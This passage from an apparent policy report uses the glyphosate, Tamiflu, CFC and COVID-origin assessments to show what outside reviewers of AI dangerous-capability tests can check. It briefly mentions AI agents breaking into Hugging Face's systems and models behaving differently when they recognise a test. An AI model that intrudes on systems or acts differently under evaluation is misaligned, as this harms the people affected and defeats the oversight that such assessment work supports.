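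The journal's co-editor, Martin van den Berg, retracted the paper after two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, formally asked for a retraction in July 2025. He told Retraction Watch that nobody had brought the matter to him before (*Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). Other papers had cited the review 614 times by then, and many kept citing it without criticism after the emails came out.

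Van den Berg's second reason matters more for assessors. Food Safety News' *Glyphosate-favorable study pulled back by scientific journal* (2025) reports that the review based its conclusion about cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, even though other studies existed. Readers were given a company's summary of its own data, presented as a peer-reviewed article by three outside scientists. A rule that admits only published work would have admitted the paper unless it also required enough detail to check the underlying studies, as IARC's rule does.

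The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer, and van den Berg did not claim that it does. Bayer said that the paper's acknowledgements had properly described Monsanto's involvement, and that regulators who made their own assessments consider glyphosate safe. The paper's acknowledgements thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions", but the paper did not list them as authors. Bayer's point about regulators is partly fair, because EFSA had read the studies themselves and did not need the review's account of them.

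### Tamiflu before the full reports

The glyphosate dispute cannot show how much difference full access makes, because the bodies also asked different questions and weighed studies differently. Tamiflu is a better test. It is the Swiss company Roche's brand of the drug oseltamivir. Governments stockpiled it in case of a flu pandemic, and the UK alone spent about £424 million. Most people recover from flu within about a week without it, so the case for stockpiling depended on whether the drug prevented serious complications and kept patients out of hospital.

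Much of the evidence for that came from a pooled analysis of ten trials, which Laurent Kaiser and colleagues published in 2003. Among patients with confirmed flu, 10.3 per cent of those on a placebo developed a chest complication that led to antibiotics, compared with 4.6 per cent of those on the drug. The share who went to hospital was 1.7 per cent on the placebo and 0.7 per cent on the drug, but those percentages represent only roughly 18 and nine patients. Roche had paid for all ten trials, and four of the six authors worked for the company. Only two of the trials had appeared in full in a journal.

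Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, relied on this analysis in a 2006 review. Three years later Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that the reviewers could not have checked the eight unpublished trials. Cochrane's team agreed and asked Roche for the data. Roche offered access under a confidentiality agreement, but the team declined. Roche did not hand over its full reports until 2013.

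A full report of this kind is called a clinical study report. A company prepares one for regulators after each trial, and it can run to thousands of pages. Along with the main results that a journal article gives, it contains the trial's original plan, later changes to that plan, the definitions of each outcome and detailed records of side effects.

### What full access changed

Tom Jefferson and colleagues published Cochrane's new review in April 2014. They had obtained 107 clinical study reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, and analysed 20 trials of Tamiflu with 9,623 participants. A year later Joanna Dobson and colleagues reanalysed the individual records of 4,328 adults from nine Tamiflu trials and disputed some of Cochrane's conclusions. The three sets of results for adults compare as follows:

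| | Kaiser and colleagues, 2003 | Cochrane, 2014 | Dobson and colleagues, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group analysed | Patients with confirmed flu | Everyone treated for suspected flu | Patients with confirmed flu |
| Time until symptoms eased | Not the subject of the analysis | 16.8 hours shorter | 25.2 hours shorter (17.8 for everyone treated) |
| Chest complications | 4.6% on the drug, 10.3% on placebo | Unconfirmed pneumonia about 1 percentage point lower | 4.9% on the drug, 8.7% on placebo |
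| Hospital admission | 0.7% on the drug, 1.7% on placebo | No clear difference | 0.6% on the drug, 1.7% on placebo |

The two later studies nearly agree on symptoms. When Dobson and colleagues counted everyone treated, their estimate of how much the drug shortened symptoms was within about an hour of Cochrane's. Both also found that the drug caused nausea and vomiting, and Cochrane estimated one extra case of vomiting for every 22 adults treated.

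The two analyses disagree about complications, partly because they counted different patients. Dobson and colleagues concentrated on people with confirmed flu, since a flu drug is unlikely to help someone with another illness. Cochrane's team replied, in effect, that doctors usually prescribe the drug before they know whether a patient has flu. The team also found signs that the drug reduces the body's production of antibodies. Because the trials used antibodies to help confirm who had flu, the drug might have changed which patients ended up in the confirmed group, and the treated and untreated patients in that group would then no longer be comparable.

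The other difficulty was that Cochrane's team found no agreed definition of "pneumonia" in the trial reports. In most cases a doctor had noted the patient's own report of the illness, without an X-ray. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the drug's effect on pneumonia was no longer statistically significant. The 2003 analysis gave the number of complications but not the forms on which doctors had recorded them, so its readers could not have discovered this.

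Dobson and colleagues got their funding from a foundation that had received a grant from Roche. This is a reason for caution, but their method is defensible and their hospital figures closely match those of 2003. Admissions were rare in every analysis, so a few more or fewer could change the result. Cochrane's finding of "no clear difference" also doesn't show that the drug has no effect. On the trial evidence alone, Tamiflu probably shortens flu by less than a day for most adults treated, and its effect on hospital admissions remains uncertain.

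Full access shifted the dispute from whether to believe Roche to which patients to count and what qualifies as pneumonia. Outsiders can follow those arguments and take a side. Access did not produce agreement or prove that the first analysis had made calculation errors.

### What a full AI test report would let a reviewer check

Most of what AI developers publish about their dangerous-capability tests resembles the 2003 analysis more than a clinical study report. One example is Anthropic's study of human uplift, which compared people with and without the model much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. A published average isn't enough to answer the questions that mattered for Tamiflu, but a reviewer with the full report could ask them. The reviewer could check whether the company decided what counted as success before it saw the results, and whether the people who graded the answers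 knew which group each participant was in. The reviewer could also check whether the analysis left out participants who dropped out or barely used the model, and whether the result would hold if it included them.

For automated tests, the equivalent of the patient records is the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did. A model may fail a hacking task because the task is too hard, because a software tool crashed or because the model refused to try. A table of scores can show a zero in all three cases, but only the first is evidence that the model lacks the ability. The reviewer would also want the original test plan and a list of abandoned runs, just as Cochrane's team wanted the trials' protocols.

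The comparison with AI has limits. Cochrane's team waited more than three years for Roche's full reports, and an AI model would be obsolete by then. Tamiflu also stayed the same during that time, but a developer may change a model between testing and release, so a full report has to identify the exact version tested. Roche could remove patients' names from its reports and release the rest, but similar redactions would not make a test of hazardous biology capabilities safe to publish.

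If a few vetted experts read such a test in private instead, the Tamiflu case suggests that one team would not be enough. Cochrane's reviewers found that the drug had no clear effect on hospital admissions, while Dobson's team found that it cut them by more than half. If only one team had seen the trial data, governments would have heard only that team's conclusion.

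## CFC production figures: publishing totals from confidential company returns

Cochrane's reviewers needed thousands of pages from Roche because their conclusions depended on the details of each trial. Ozone scientists needed far less from the makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They only had to know how much the whole industry had produced and what customers used the gases for. Each company could therefore show its own figures to only an accountant, who added up the returns and published the totals.

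### Why scientists needed the figures

The damage a tonne of CFCs does depends partly on how long the gas survives in the air. To estimate this lifetime, scientists compare the amount people have released with the amount still there. An account from the National Academies Press gives a lifetime of about 75 years for CFC-11 and more than 100 for CFC-12, the two most important CFCs. At the time, the average CFC molecule had been in the atmosphere for only 10 to 12 years, so about 90 per cent of the gas remained.

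Because so little of the gas has been lost, a small error in the release figure causes a large error in the estimate of how long the gas lasts. Suppose people have released 100 tonnes and 90 are left. If companies report only 95, the loss looks like 5 tonnes instead of 10, and the gas seems to last about twice as long as it does.

Companies also reported their sales by use, because scientists could not estimate emissions from production figures alone. The propellant in a spray can escapes when someone uses the can, while the gas in closed-cell foam leaks out over many years. Aerosols accounted for 57 per cent of reported CFC-11 sales in 1976 but only 33 per cent in 1981, while closed-cell foam rose from 15 to 34 per cent. A scientist who assumed the 1976 mix would have overestimated emissions in 1981.

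These figures were commercially sensitive. Rivals could have used a producer's annual output to work out its market share, and its sales by use to see which markets it was winning or losing. Competitors who exchange such information can also risk breaching competition law.

### The accountants' survey

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, organised the survey. Producers sent their questionnaires directly to an accounting firm, Alexander Grant & Company, which published annual totals going back to 1931. The programme was running by the late 1970s, and a 1977 journal article had already set out how to calculate releases from production.

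After governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the producers formed a joint research programme, the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS), which took over the series. AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production* covers ten gases, and its early CFC-11 figures are the accountants' totals converted from pounds to tonnes. Another AFEAS table continues the CFC-11 series to 2000.

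*1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982), a Chemical Manufacturers Association report on the gases now called CFC-11 and CFC-12, lists the 20 companies that took part. They include Du Pont, Hoechst, Imperial Chemical Industries and Union Carbide, which had stopped production in 1977. The report does not show what any individual company reported.

The arrangement protected the companies' secrets but did little to ensure that their returns were accurate. The accountants wrote that they "made no attempt to independently verify" the questionnaires. They published a margin of error of about 1.2 per cent for total CFC-11 production, calculated from the companies' own estimates of their errors. They treated those errors as independent, so the margin allows for an honest mistake at one firm but not for several firms deliberately misstating their figures in the same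 direction.

American rules for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products, are stricter. According to EPA guidance (2024), independent accountants must examine the records of HFC producers, importers and exporters every year and report their findings. An accountant who collects AI developers' test results could either just compile them or also examine the records behind them, and an assessment body should tell its readers which the accountant did.

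The survey's coverage also varied. In 1981 the reporting companies made an estimated 93 per cent of the world's CFC-11 but only 78 per cent of its CFC-12. The accountants had to guess most of the rest. Published Soviet figures for 1968 to 1975 showed output growing by 18 per cent a year, so the accountants assumed the same growth in every other year. They assumed that Eastern Europe produced 15 per cent as much as the Soviet Union and that China produced none.

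These guesses were unreliable. For the previous edition, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981), the accountants averaged the reporting companies' own estimates for the missing countries and got 484 million pounds of CFC-11 up to 1980. The later method gives about 253 million for the same years, while the CFC-12 estimate rose from 789 million to about 1,164 million. A range would have been more useful to readers than either single number.

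Neither edition states a minimum number of producers for a published total, and one table shows why such a rule is useful. The table combines figures for four companies in India and Argentina. The two Argentine firms stopped production in 1979, so the totals for 1980 and 1981 covered only the two Indian companies, although the table's title still referred to four. Either Indian company could subtract its own output from the total to get a figure for the other. This probably did little harm, since the accountants had estimated these totals from earlier data.

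### How the ozone assessments used the totals

After a conference in Munich in December 1978, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) asked all governments for their annual CFC production figures and published the replies in its ozone bulletin with the industry's totals. The accountants' reports also went to UNEP's Co-ordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer, which assessed the science before the Montreal Protocol existed.

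Du Pont, the largest company on the list, calculated how much gas had escaped. Although Du Pont was a producer, it used the published totals and a published method, so a scientist who doubted the result could repeat the calculation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *World Production and Release of Chlorofluorocarbons 11 and 12 Through 1981* (1982) notes that release figures became more important as the record of atmospheric measurements grew longer. AFEAS later commissioned a survey of foam and changed its assumptions about how quickly the gas leaks from it.

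Industry contributed text as well as figures. The 1989 ozone assessment included AFEAS's own report on CFC substitutes as its second volume, with the sponsoring companies named in an annex.

### Confidential returns from governments

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report production, imports and exports of each controlled substance to the Ozone Secretariat. At their first meeting they agreed how it should treat confidential returns, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/11*:

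- A government that considers its data confidential must ask for a guarantee of professional secrecy when it submits them.
- The secretariat combines figures from several countries so that nobody can identify the confidential ones, and publishes a world total for each substance.
- Another government can see the confidential figures if it applies in writing under the relevant article of the Protocol and promises not to disclose them.
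- The secretariat makes the data available in confidence when governments need them to settle a dispute.

The third provision would be the hardest to copy for AI. A CFC return gives tonnages, which a rival government can do little harm with. Few governments would let another state read detailed test results on what a model can do in a cyberattack, even with a written promise of confidentiality.

The Ozone Secretariat's data report to the third meeting totalled imports and exports by regional group but gave consumption country by country. The United States went further and published CFC allowances by company, because it needed to share out a quota. The Code of Federal Regulations bases each allowance on what the company produced or imported in 1986, and lists 22,683,833 kilograms of CFC-11 for Allied-Signal. The published allowances were therefore close to the figures that the companies had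 kept from one another.

Industry members also sit on the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), whose working groups relied on rival firms' experts to correct one another. TEAP's *Task Force on Emissions Discrepancies Report* (2006) opens with a disclaimer that neither the members nor "the companies and organisations that employ them" endorse any of the technical options discussed. The disclaimer shows that members have commercial employers but does not limit those employers' influence. An industry member who knows one company's return can also work out more from a total than an ordinary reader can.

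### How a total can give a company away

When only two companies contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. If one reported 60 and the total is 100, the other reported 40. With three contributors, any two can pool their figures and calculate the third's.

Counting contributors is not enough, because one large company can dominate a total. Statisticians use the p% rule to deal with this. It allows publication only if the total minus the two largest contributions is at least p per cent of the largest:

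total − largest − second largest ≥ (p ÷ 100) × largest

The second-largest company is in the best position to guess the largest one's figure. It subtracts its own return from the total, and the rest is the most that the largest company can have reported. Only the smaller companies' returns stop this guess from being exact. With p set at 10, two sets of four returns give different results:

| Returns | Total | Left after removing the two largest | As a share of the largest | Publish? |
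|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100 | 30 | 75% | Yes |
| 70, 25, 3, 2 | 100 | 5 | About 7% | No |

In the second case, the company that reported 25 knows that the others reported 75 between them. Its guess of 75 for the leader would be only 5 too high. A rule requiring at least three contributors would have allowed both totals. Under the p% rule, a total from two companies always fails because nothing is left after subtracting both companies' figures.

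Few companies train the most advanced AI models, so many totals would include barely enough companies to keep each one's result confidential. Developers also publish some of their own results. If two out of four have done so, anyone can subtract those results from the total to get the combined figure for the other two. Each of those two can then subtract its own result to find the other's. Publishing an average is no safer, because readers can multiply it by the number of companies to get the total.

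Changes between editions can also reveal a single developer's figure. If a fifth developer joins and the total rises from 100 to 130 while the other four figures barely change, the new developer probably reported about 30.

Many AI results are a simple pass or fail, and the p% rule is of little use for these. An assessor who writes that all four developers failed a safeguard test reveals every company's result. If the assessor writes that only one failed, that company can tell that the other three passed. California's planned anonymised reports could have the same problem.

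A total that reveals no company's confidential figures may still be the wrong statistic for AI. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whichever company made it, so ozone scientists wanted the industry total. With AI, the greatest danger may come from one badly protected model, and an average would hide its weakness. A total of 12 serious incidents could mean three at each of four developers or all 12 at one, and a government would respond very differently to each case.

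An assessor could publish the worst result without naming the company. Governments would then at least know how bad the worst case is, but suspicion would fall on all four developers, and the three with better results might prefer the assessor to name the fourth.

### New emissions from a gas that nobody reported making

Totals also leave out production that nobody reports. Governments reported almost no CFC-11 production from 2006, and the Montreal Protocol required them to end CFC production by 2010. Old products, mostly foam, still contained about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008, so emissions would continue for a while, but they should have fallen as this stock ran down.

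Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had risen instead. The concentration of CFC-11 in the air fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They used a simple model of the atmosphere and an assumed CFC-11 lifetime of 57.5 years to calculate the emissions that would explain these readings. Emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of about 13,000 tonnes a year (give or take 5,000), or roughly 25 per cent.

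Changes in air circulation could have produced some of the slowdown, so Montzka and colleagues looked for other signs of new emissions. The gap in concentration between the Northern Hemisphere, where most emissions occur, and the Southern Hemisphere had grown by 50 per cent. It did not grow when they simulated the atmosphere with constant emissions. After 2012, autumn readings of CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii also began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. But the more detailed simulations suggested that the increase in emissions might be as much as 50 per cent smaller than the simple model indicated.

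Old foam was an unlikely source. It could explain the readings only if the share of gas escaping from old products each year had doubled over 15 years. Demolishing old buildings should also have raised emissions first in the rich countries that had used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

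A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) located the source of much of the increase. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* says that the rise in Chinese emissions made up a substantial fraction of the global rise and probably came from new production. The measurements could not identify the industry responsible, but campaigners and the New York Times had reported that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas. The Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants.

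Governments also became more willing to share information. At their meeting in Quito in November 2018, they promised to provide all available data on illegal CFC-11 (Battesti, 2018), and in September 2019 a TEAP task force reported on the unexpected emissions (TEAP, 2019). *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) uses readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to estimate that eastern China's emissions had fallen back by 2019, to about 5,000 tonnes a year compared with about 7,200 before 2013.

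The illegal producers of the missing tonnes presumably filed no returns, so publishing each company's figures instead of totals would not have exposed them. Treating the returns as complete would have been an error, because an independent measurement was available.

### Could anyone measure AI from outside?

Outsiders' tests of released models come closest to air sampling, because they don't require files from the developer. If a company reports that its model refuses nearly all dangerous requests and outside testers regularly get through, somebody has to explain the difference. But the company can close the testers' accounts or change the model between tests, and outsiders cannot test a model that the company uses only internally.

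Victims' records are another possible check. Hugging Face could examine its own systems after OpenAI's agents broke in, so some of the evidence was beyond OpenAI's control. These records can reveal a serious failure that a developer has missed or kept quiet, but only after someone has been attacked. They can't reveal a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet.

Electricity use and chip purchases could help outsiders estimate a developer's computing power. An assessor might then ask about a large training run that the developer had not mentioned. These figures would not show what the resulting model could do.

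None of these checks is as good as the one for CFCs, mainly because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and spreads around the world, so emissions, losses and the amount in the air have to balance. Unreported production shows up as a surplus that scientists can measure in Hawaii. AI test results do not have to add up to any outside quantity, so no instrument will detect the ones that a developer leaves out. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

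The CFC-11 check was also slow. Emissions rose after 2012, but Montzka and colleagues did not publish their finding until 2018, which would be far too late for a warning about an AI model. They could detect the rise only because scientists had been measuring the gas for decades before anyone suspected illegal production. An assessment body for AI could begin a comparable record now by having an independent group run the same private tests on every major model at release, even when there is no reason to doubt the developer's results.

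## The origin of COVID-19: one assessment denied evidence, others based on secret evidence

Air samples from Hawaii revealed CFC-11 that no company had reported, but no instrument can now detect how SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, first infected a person. The evidence would be in patients' samples, market records and laboratory files from late 2019, most of them in China. Advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for this evidence and received only some of it. US intelligence agencies had secret evidence, which they withheld when they published their conclusions. An AI assessment body could likewise receive only some of the evidence it requests, or publish conclusions without the secret evidence behind them.

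### An advisory group that can only ask

Experts from WHO and China searched together for the source of the virus in early 2021 and did not find it. That November, WHO's Director-General set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). Under WHO's *Terms of Reference* (2021), the group's job is to advise on how to investigate new pathogens and to evaluate the findings on SARS-CoV-2. WHO chose the group's 27 members after an open call. They serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from any government.

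These terms do not let SAGO demand a document, enter a laboratory or penalise a refusal. The group advises WHO, which decides whether to publish the group's reports. Members must keep their deliberations confidential and treat the documents they receive as the property of WHO or its partners.

The UN panel on AI has no such rule for confidential documents, so SAGO gave a government worried about leaks more reassurance than the panel would give a developer. SAGO still did not get the most important files, so a confidentiality rule is not enough to obtain evidence from a holder that doesn't want to share it.

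### The requests and the answers

SAGO met 52 times before it published WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) on 27 June 2025. Chinese institutions, including the national Center for Disease Control and Prevention, gave presentations to the group, and it also spoke to researchers and journalists. But it had no access to original raw data from any source. The report describes these requests:

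| Request | Addressed to | Answer by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff health records, biosafety documents, audits and staff interviews at two laboratories in Wuhan | China | China refused |
| 508 virus sequences from patients in January and February 2020 | A Chinese genetic data centre | The centre had not released them |
| Other early virus sequences | China | The first genome came quickly, but data from market samples came only in 2023 |
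| Details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets and the farms they came from | China | Still missing |
| The data behind government reports on the origin | United States | The government did not grant access |
| The data behind a government report on the origin | Germany | The government replied that it was still preparing the report |

One of the two laboratories belongs to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses, and the other to the city's disease control centre. Institute representatives assured the 2021 mission verbally that staff followed proper procedures. In April 2025 China declared that its part of the search was finished, but SAGO disagrees. China has also proposed similar investigations of laboratories in other countries.

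The market samples show the harm a delay can do. Chinese researchers collected them in January 2020 at the Huanan Seafood Market, but SAGO learned of the genetic data only in 2023, after foreign scientists had analysed them. The data contained what SAGO now calls the most compelling evidence of a possible spillover from animals. In some stalls, researchers had found both the virus and DNA from species that can catch it. By 2023, it was too late to test the animals.

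### What SAGO concluded

SAGO examined four hypotheses and reached a different conclusion on each:

- **An animal infected people**, either a bat or another species that had caught the virus. SAGO calls this the "best supported hypothesis by the available scientific data", but cannot conclude when, where or how it happened.
- **A laboratory or fieldwork accident** infected a researcher. SAGO could not assess this without the Wuhan records. It can "not be ruled out, nor can it be proven" until more information arrives.
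- **Imported frozen food** carried the virus to a market. SAGO has found no new evidence for this since its first report in 2022.
- **Scientists deliberately altered the virus**, which then escaped. SAGO found no scientific evidence that favours this over natural evolution and does not consider it the likely source, although it accepts that biological data do not refute it.

The hypothesis "best supported by the available data" may not be the most probable one, because what is available depends partly on what governments released. Early investigators also concentrated on the Huanan market, and the first official case definition included a link to it, which made unconnected cases easier to miss. The animal hypothesis has better support than these problems suggest, since many early patients with no known link to the market lived near it. WHO's advisers make a weaker argument when they say that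 nobody has presented evidence of a laboratory accident beyond speculation, because such evidence would most likely be in the records that China refused to hand over.

The press release for the report, WHO (2025), lost these distinctions. In it, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said that all hypotheses remained on the table. That is true, but it suggests that SAGO rated the frozen-food theory and the animal origin equally. Probabilities or levels of confidence might have prevented this, but SAGO gave none.

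Four of the 27 members are missing from the list of authors. Yungui Yang of China, Vladimir Dedkov of Russia and Sowath Ly of Cambodia asked WHO not to name them. Carlos Morel also asked this and resigned two weeks before publication. The report gives no reasons, so readers cannot tell whether the four rejected the findings or feared repercussions in their own countries. Yang is deputy director of the Beijing Institute of Genomics, which had presented evidence to the group. A fifth member, Maria Guzman of Cuba, stayed on as an author, and a footnote records that she opposed evaluating the laboratory hypothesis at all, which is more useful to readers than an unexplained absence.

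Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) reports wide criticism that SAGO found nothing new, and blames this largely on the data that China never provided. The search continues, and WHO's *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026) named 24 people for a SAGO term that runs until 2028.

### What the US agencies published

In 2021 the US president gave the country's intelligence agencies 90 days to review the origin of the virus. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them, gave the classified result to the president and policymakers, and then released ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021). The agencies agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon but split over how it had reached people. They have published further judgements since:

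| | Natural exposure to an animal | Laboratory or research incident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, low confidence | One agency, moderate confidence | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the council | FBI (moderate confidence), Department of Energy (low) | CIA and one other agency |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the council | FBI (moderate), Department of Energy (low), CIA (low) | One agency, by subtraction |

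A 2023 law required U.S. intelligence agencies to declassify information on links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the pandemic. The resulting report found no direct evidence that the pandemic began with an incident there, according to Rappler's *No direct evidence COVID started in Wuhan lab* (2023). Some material stayed in a classified annex, which the agencies describe as "consistent with the unclassified assessments" in a passage reproduced in The Black Vault's *Potential Links Between the Wuhan Institute of Virology* (2023). This is close to a redaction statement, but the people who removed the material also wrote the assurance. U.S. Right to Know's *Report shows U.S. intelligence on the Wuhan Institute of Virology is thin*, an article by an advocacy group, objects that the report left out the names and symptoms of institute staff who fell ill in autumn 2019, although the law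 required them.

The CIA's move in January 2025 from undecided to favoring a laboratory origin is the hardest part for an outsider to follow. Fortune (2025) reported that the change did not result from new intelligence. The Biden administration had asked for the review, and President Trump's new CIA director, John Ratcliffe, released it two days after taking office. The agency may have had good analytical reasons for the change, but readers cannot examine them and will wonder whether politics played a part. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a web page subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19", then presented the laboratory explanation as fact.

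*The Lab-Leak Memos* (Hart, 2026), a newsletter that plainly favours the laboratory explanation, quotes a National Intelligence Council memo from January 2025 that was released in 2026. According to the memo, two agencies changed their confidence levels "because of new reporting", but the censors removed the agencies' names. They also at first blacked out the sentence "CIA has low confidence in this judgment", which the CIA had already made public. An earlier memo in the same release shows that the Department of Energy relies on other agencies to collect intelligence on the question. Its agreement with the FBI may therefore rest partly on the same sources, and the number of agencies that agree is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

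In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released another set of records. The agencies still had no definitive conclusion, according to *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026).

### Probability and confidence under ICD 203

US intelligence analysts write under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Like the IPCC's guidance, it distinguishes probability from confidence.

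The directive has seven terms for probability: almost no chance (1–5 per cent), very unlikely (5–20), unlikely (20–45), roughly even chance (45–55), likely (55–80), very likely (80–95) and almost certain (95–99). It also allows one set of synonyms, such as "probable" for "likely". In IPCC reports, "likely" starts at 66 per cent rather than 55, so a minister who reads both kinds of report has to remember which scale applies.

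Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability term in the same sentence, because readers would confuse them. An agency can call an event "likely" and say in a separate sentence that it has low confidence because its only source is second-hand.

The 2021 assessment breaks this rule. It states that most agencies "assess with low confidence that SARS-CoV-2 probably was not genetically engineered", which combines the two scales in one sentence.

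The directive also never defines low, moderate and high confidence. National Intelligence University (2024) found that agencies use different criteria, in an internal critique that ODNI released in response to a freedom of information request. All agencies emphasise the quality of sources, but some also consider how many assumptions they made, how difficult the question was or whether someone might be deceiving them. The FBI's "moderate" and the Department of Energy's "low" may therefore reflect different criteria as well as different evidence. National Intelligence University also notes that the likelihood and confidence scales are not fully separable, since it makes little sense to call an invasion "almost certain" with low confidence. The IPCC largely avoids this problem by normally using likelihood terms only for findings with high confidence.

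### How the same evidence gave different answers

During the 2021 review, analysts spent two days comparing each intelligence report with both hypotheses. According to ODNI, they found most of the reporting consistent with both and judged the rest not credible. Because the reporting could not help the agencies choose between the hypotheses, their answers depended heavily on what else they considered important.

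Those who favoured an animal origin pointed to earlier coronaviruses that came from animals, and to the many hunters, farmers and traders who handle wildlife. They also noted that the institute's behaviour in early 2020 suggested its staff did not know of the virus before the outbreak. The agency that favoured a laboratory incident gave more weight to the risks of coronavirus research. Its analysts also noted that the first known clusters were all in Wuhan, and that the institute's researchers brought samples there from across China.

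A small difference in starting points can produce opposite conclusions. Suppose one agency begins with a 60 per cent probability of an animal origin and another with 45 per cent. Both then read a report that is 1.1 times more probable if the virus came from an animal than if it came from a laboratory. The first agency moves to about 62 per cent and the second to about 47. They reacted to the evidence in the same way, but the first will announce that an animal origin is more likely and the second that a laboratory incident is. Low confidence means that a modest amount of new evidence could reverse either answer.

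### What a reader can check

A virologist who doubts SAGO's interpretation of the market data can look up the cited studies and redo the analysis. The virologist can also see which records SAGO lacked and which hypothesis they concern, but has no more power than SAGO to obtain them.

Readers can check less of the intelligence assessments. They can check the scientific arguments, many of which rest on published papers, but not the secret reports or the weight each agency gave them. The agencies may know more than SAGO, though their published conclusions suggest that the secret evidence was not decisive. ODNI helped readers by reporting that agencies with access to the secret evidence still disagreed. If it had published only a majority view, readers would have imagined a much stronger secret case than existed.

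SAGO could not check the secret evidence either, because the US government refused its request. SAGO summarised the American reports, warned of possible political bias and based its conclusions mainly on peer-reviewed work. An AI assessment body can likewise report a government's unsupported statement about a model and name the government, but it should not count the statement as a finding its own experts have verified.

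### Is a refusal evidence?

Many people see China's refusal as evidence that the laboratory's records are damaging, because they think China would have published harmless records to end the accusations. The argument has some force. According to U.S. Right to Know, the 2023 intelligence report states that Chinese authorities investigated the institute in early 2020 and tested its workers' blood for signs of exposure. Negative results would help China and be fairly easy to release.

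How much a refusal proves depends on how often an innocent government would also refuse:

odds of an accident after the refusal = odds before × (chance of refusal if there was an accident ÷ chance of refusal if there was none)

Suppose a reader thinks an accident is 30 per cent likely, and that a government with an accident to hide would refuse 95 per cent of the time. If an innocent government would refuse only 20 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the probability of an accident to about 67 per cent. If it would refuse 80 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to about 34 per cent.

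The higher refusal rate seems closer to the truth. ODNI attributes China's behaviour partly to uncertainty about where an investigation might lead and partly to frustration at political pressure. The agencies also judged that Chinese officials probably did not know in the first months whether an accident had happened. An inspection might expose unrelated safety lapses, and any government would hesitate to set a precedent of admitting foreign inspectors. China was also slow to release the market data, which turned out to support an animal origin. The United States also refused WHO's request, either to protect its sources or for reasons it did not give, and people don't generally take that as proof of an American accident.

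SAGO was therefore right not to count the refusal as support for the laboratory hypothesis. But a refusal still limits how confident an assessor can be in the rival hypothesis, even if it barely changes which hypothesis looks more probable.

The same test works for AI developers. A company that refuses every outside request reveals little about any one model, because it would have refused whatever the results were. An assessor has more reason to worry if a company shared its biology results for five models and withholds them for the sixth, though the sixth set may contain more hazardous detail. Readers of METR's Frontier Risk Report have to make a similar judgment about a company's absence when the company was free to withdraw.

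### A public register of requests

An AI assessment body should tell readers what it asked for and who refused, as SAGO did, but more systematically. WHO's report spreads the requests over several chapters and gives no date for most of them, but it includes a table of recommended studies with the status of each. It clearly explains how the missing laboratory records affect its conclusion, but is vaguer about what the 508 virus sequences might change.

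An AI assessment could keep a register of its data requests, recording the date, the recipient, the answer and the effect on the conclusion. One entry might record that on 3 March the assessment body asked a developer for all its biological tests of a named model, including abandoned runs, and that on 17 April the developer sent average scores but withheld the transcripts because of hazardous content. It would also record that the body therefore lowered its confidence, from high to medium, that the model gives novices little help.

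The last part is the most valuable and the easiest to distort. An assessor who waits until a company refuses to decide how much the missing evidence matters may exaggerate its importance to punish the company, or play it down to protect the chapter's conclusions. ICD 203 tells intelligence analysts to identify evidence that would change their judgement, and the 2021 assessment names two such discoveries: the specific route by which an animal infected a person, and proof that a Wuhan laboratory had the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak. An AI body could likewise write down what each possible answer would change before it sends the request.

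Developers might object that a public register would shame them for keeping legitimate secrets, or that a request could itself reveal an unreleased model. The body could describe sensitive items in general terms and print the company's reason beside each refusal. Some companies might still stop talking to it informally, which would hurt a body that depends on goodwill.

The assessor also cannot list tests in a register if it has never heard of them, so it should first ask every developer for a complete list of its tests. Each entry should stay open to updates after publication. Germany, for example, told WHO that it would reply once its report was finished, and readers should be able to find out whether it did.

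## METR's Frontier Risk Report: an outside assessor with access to four AI developers

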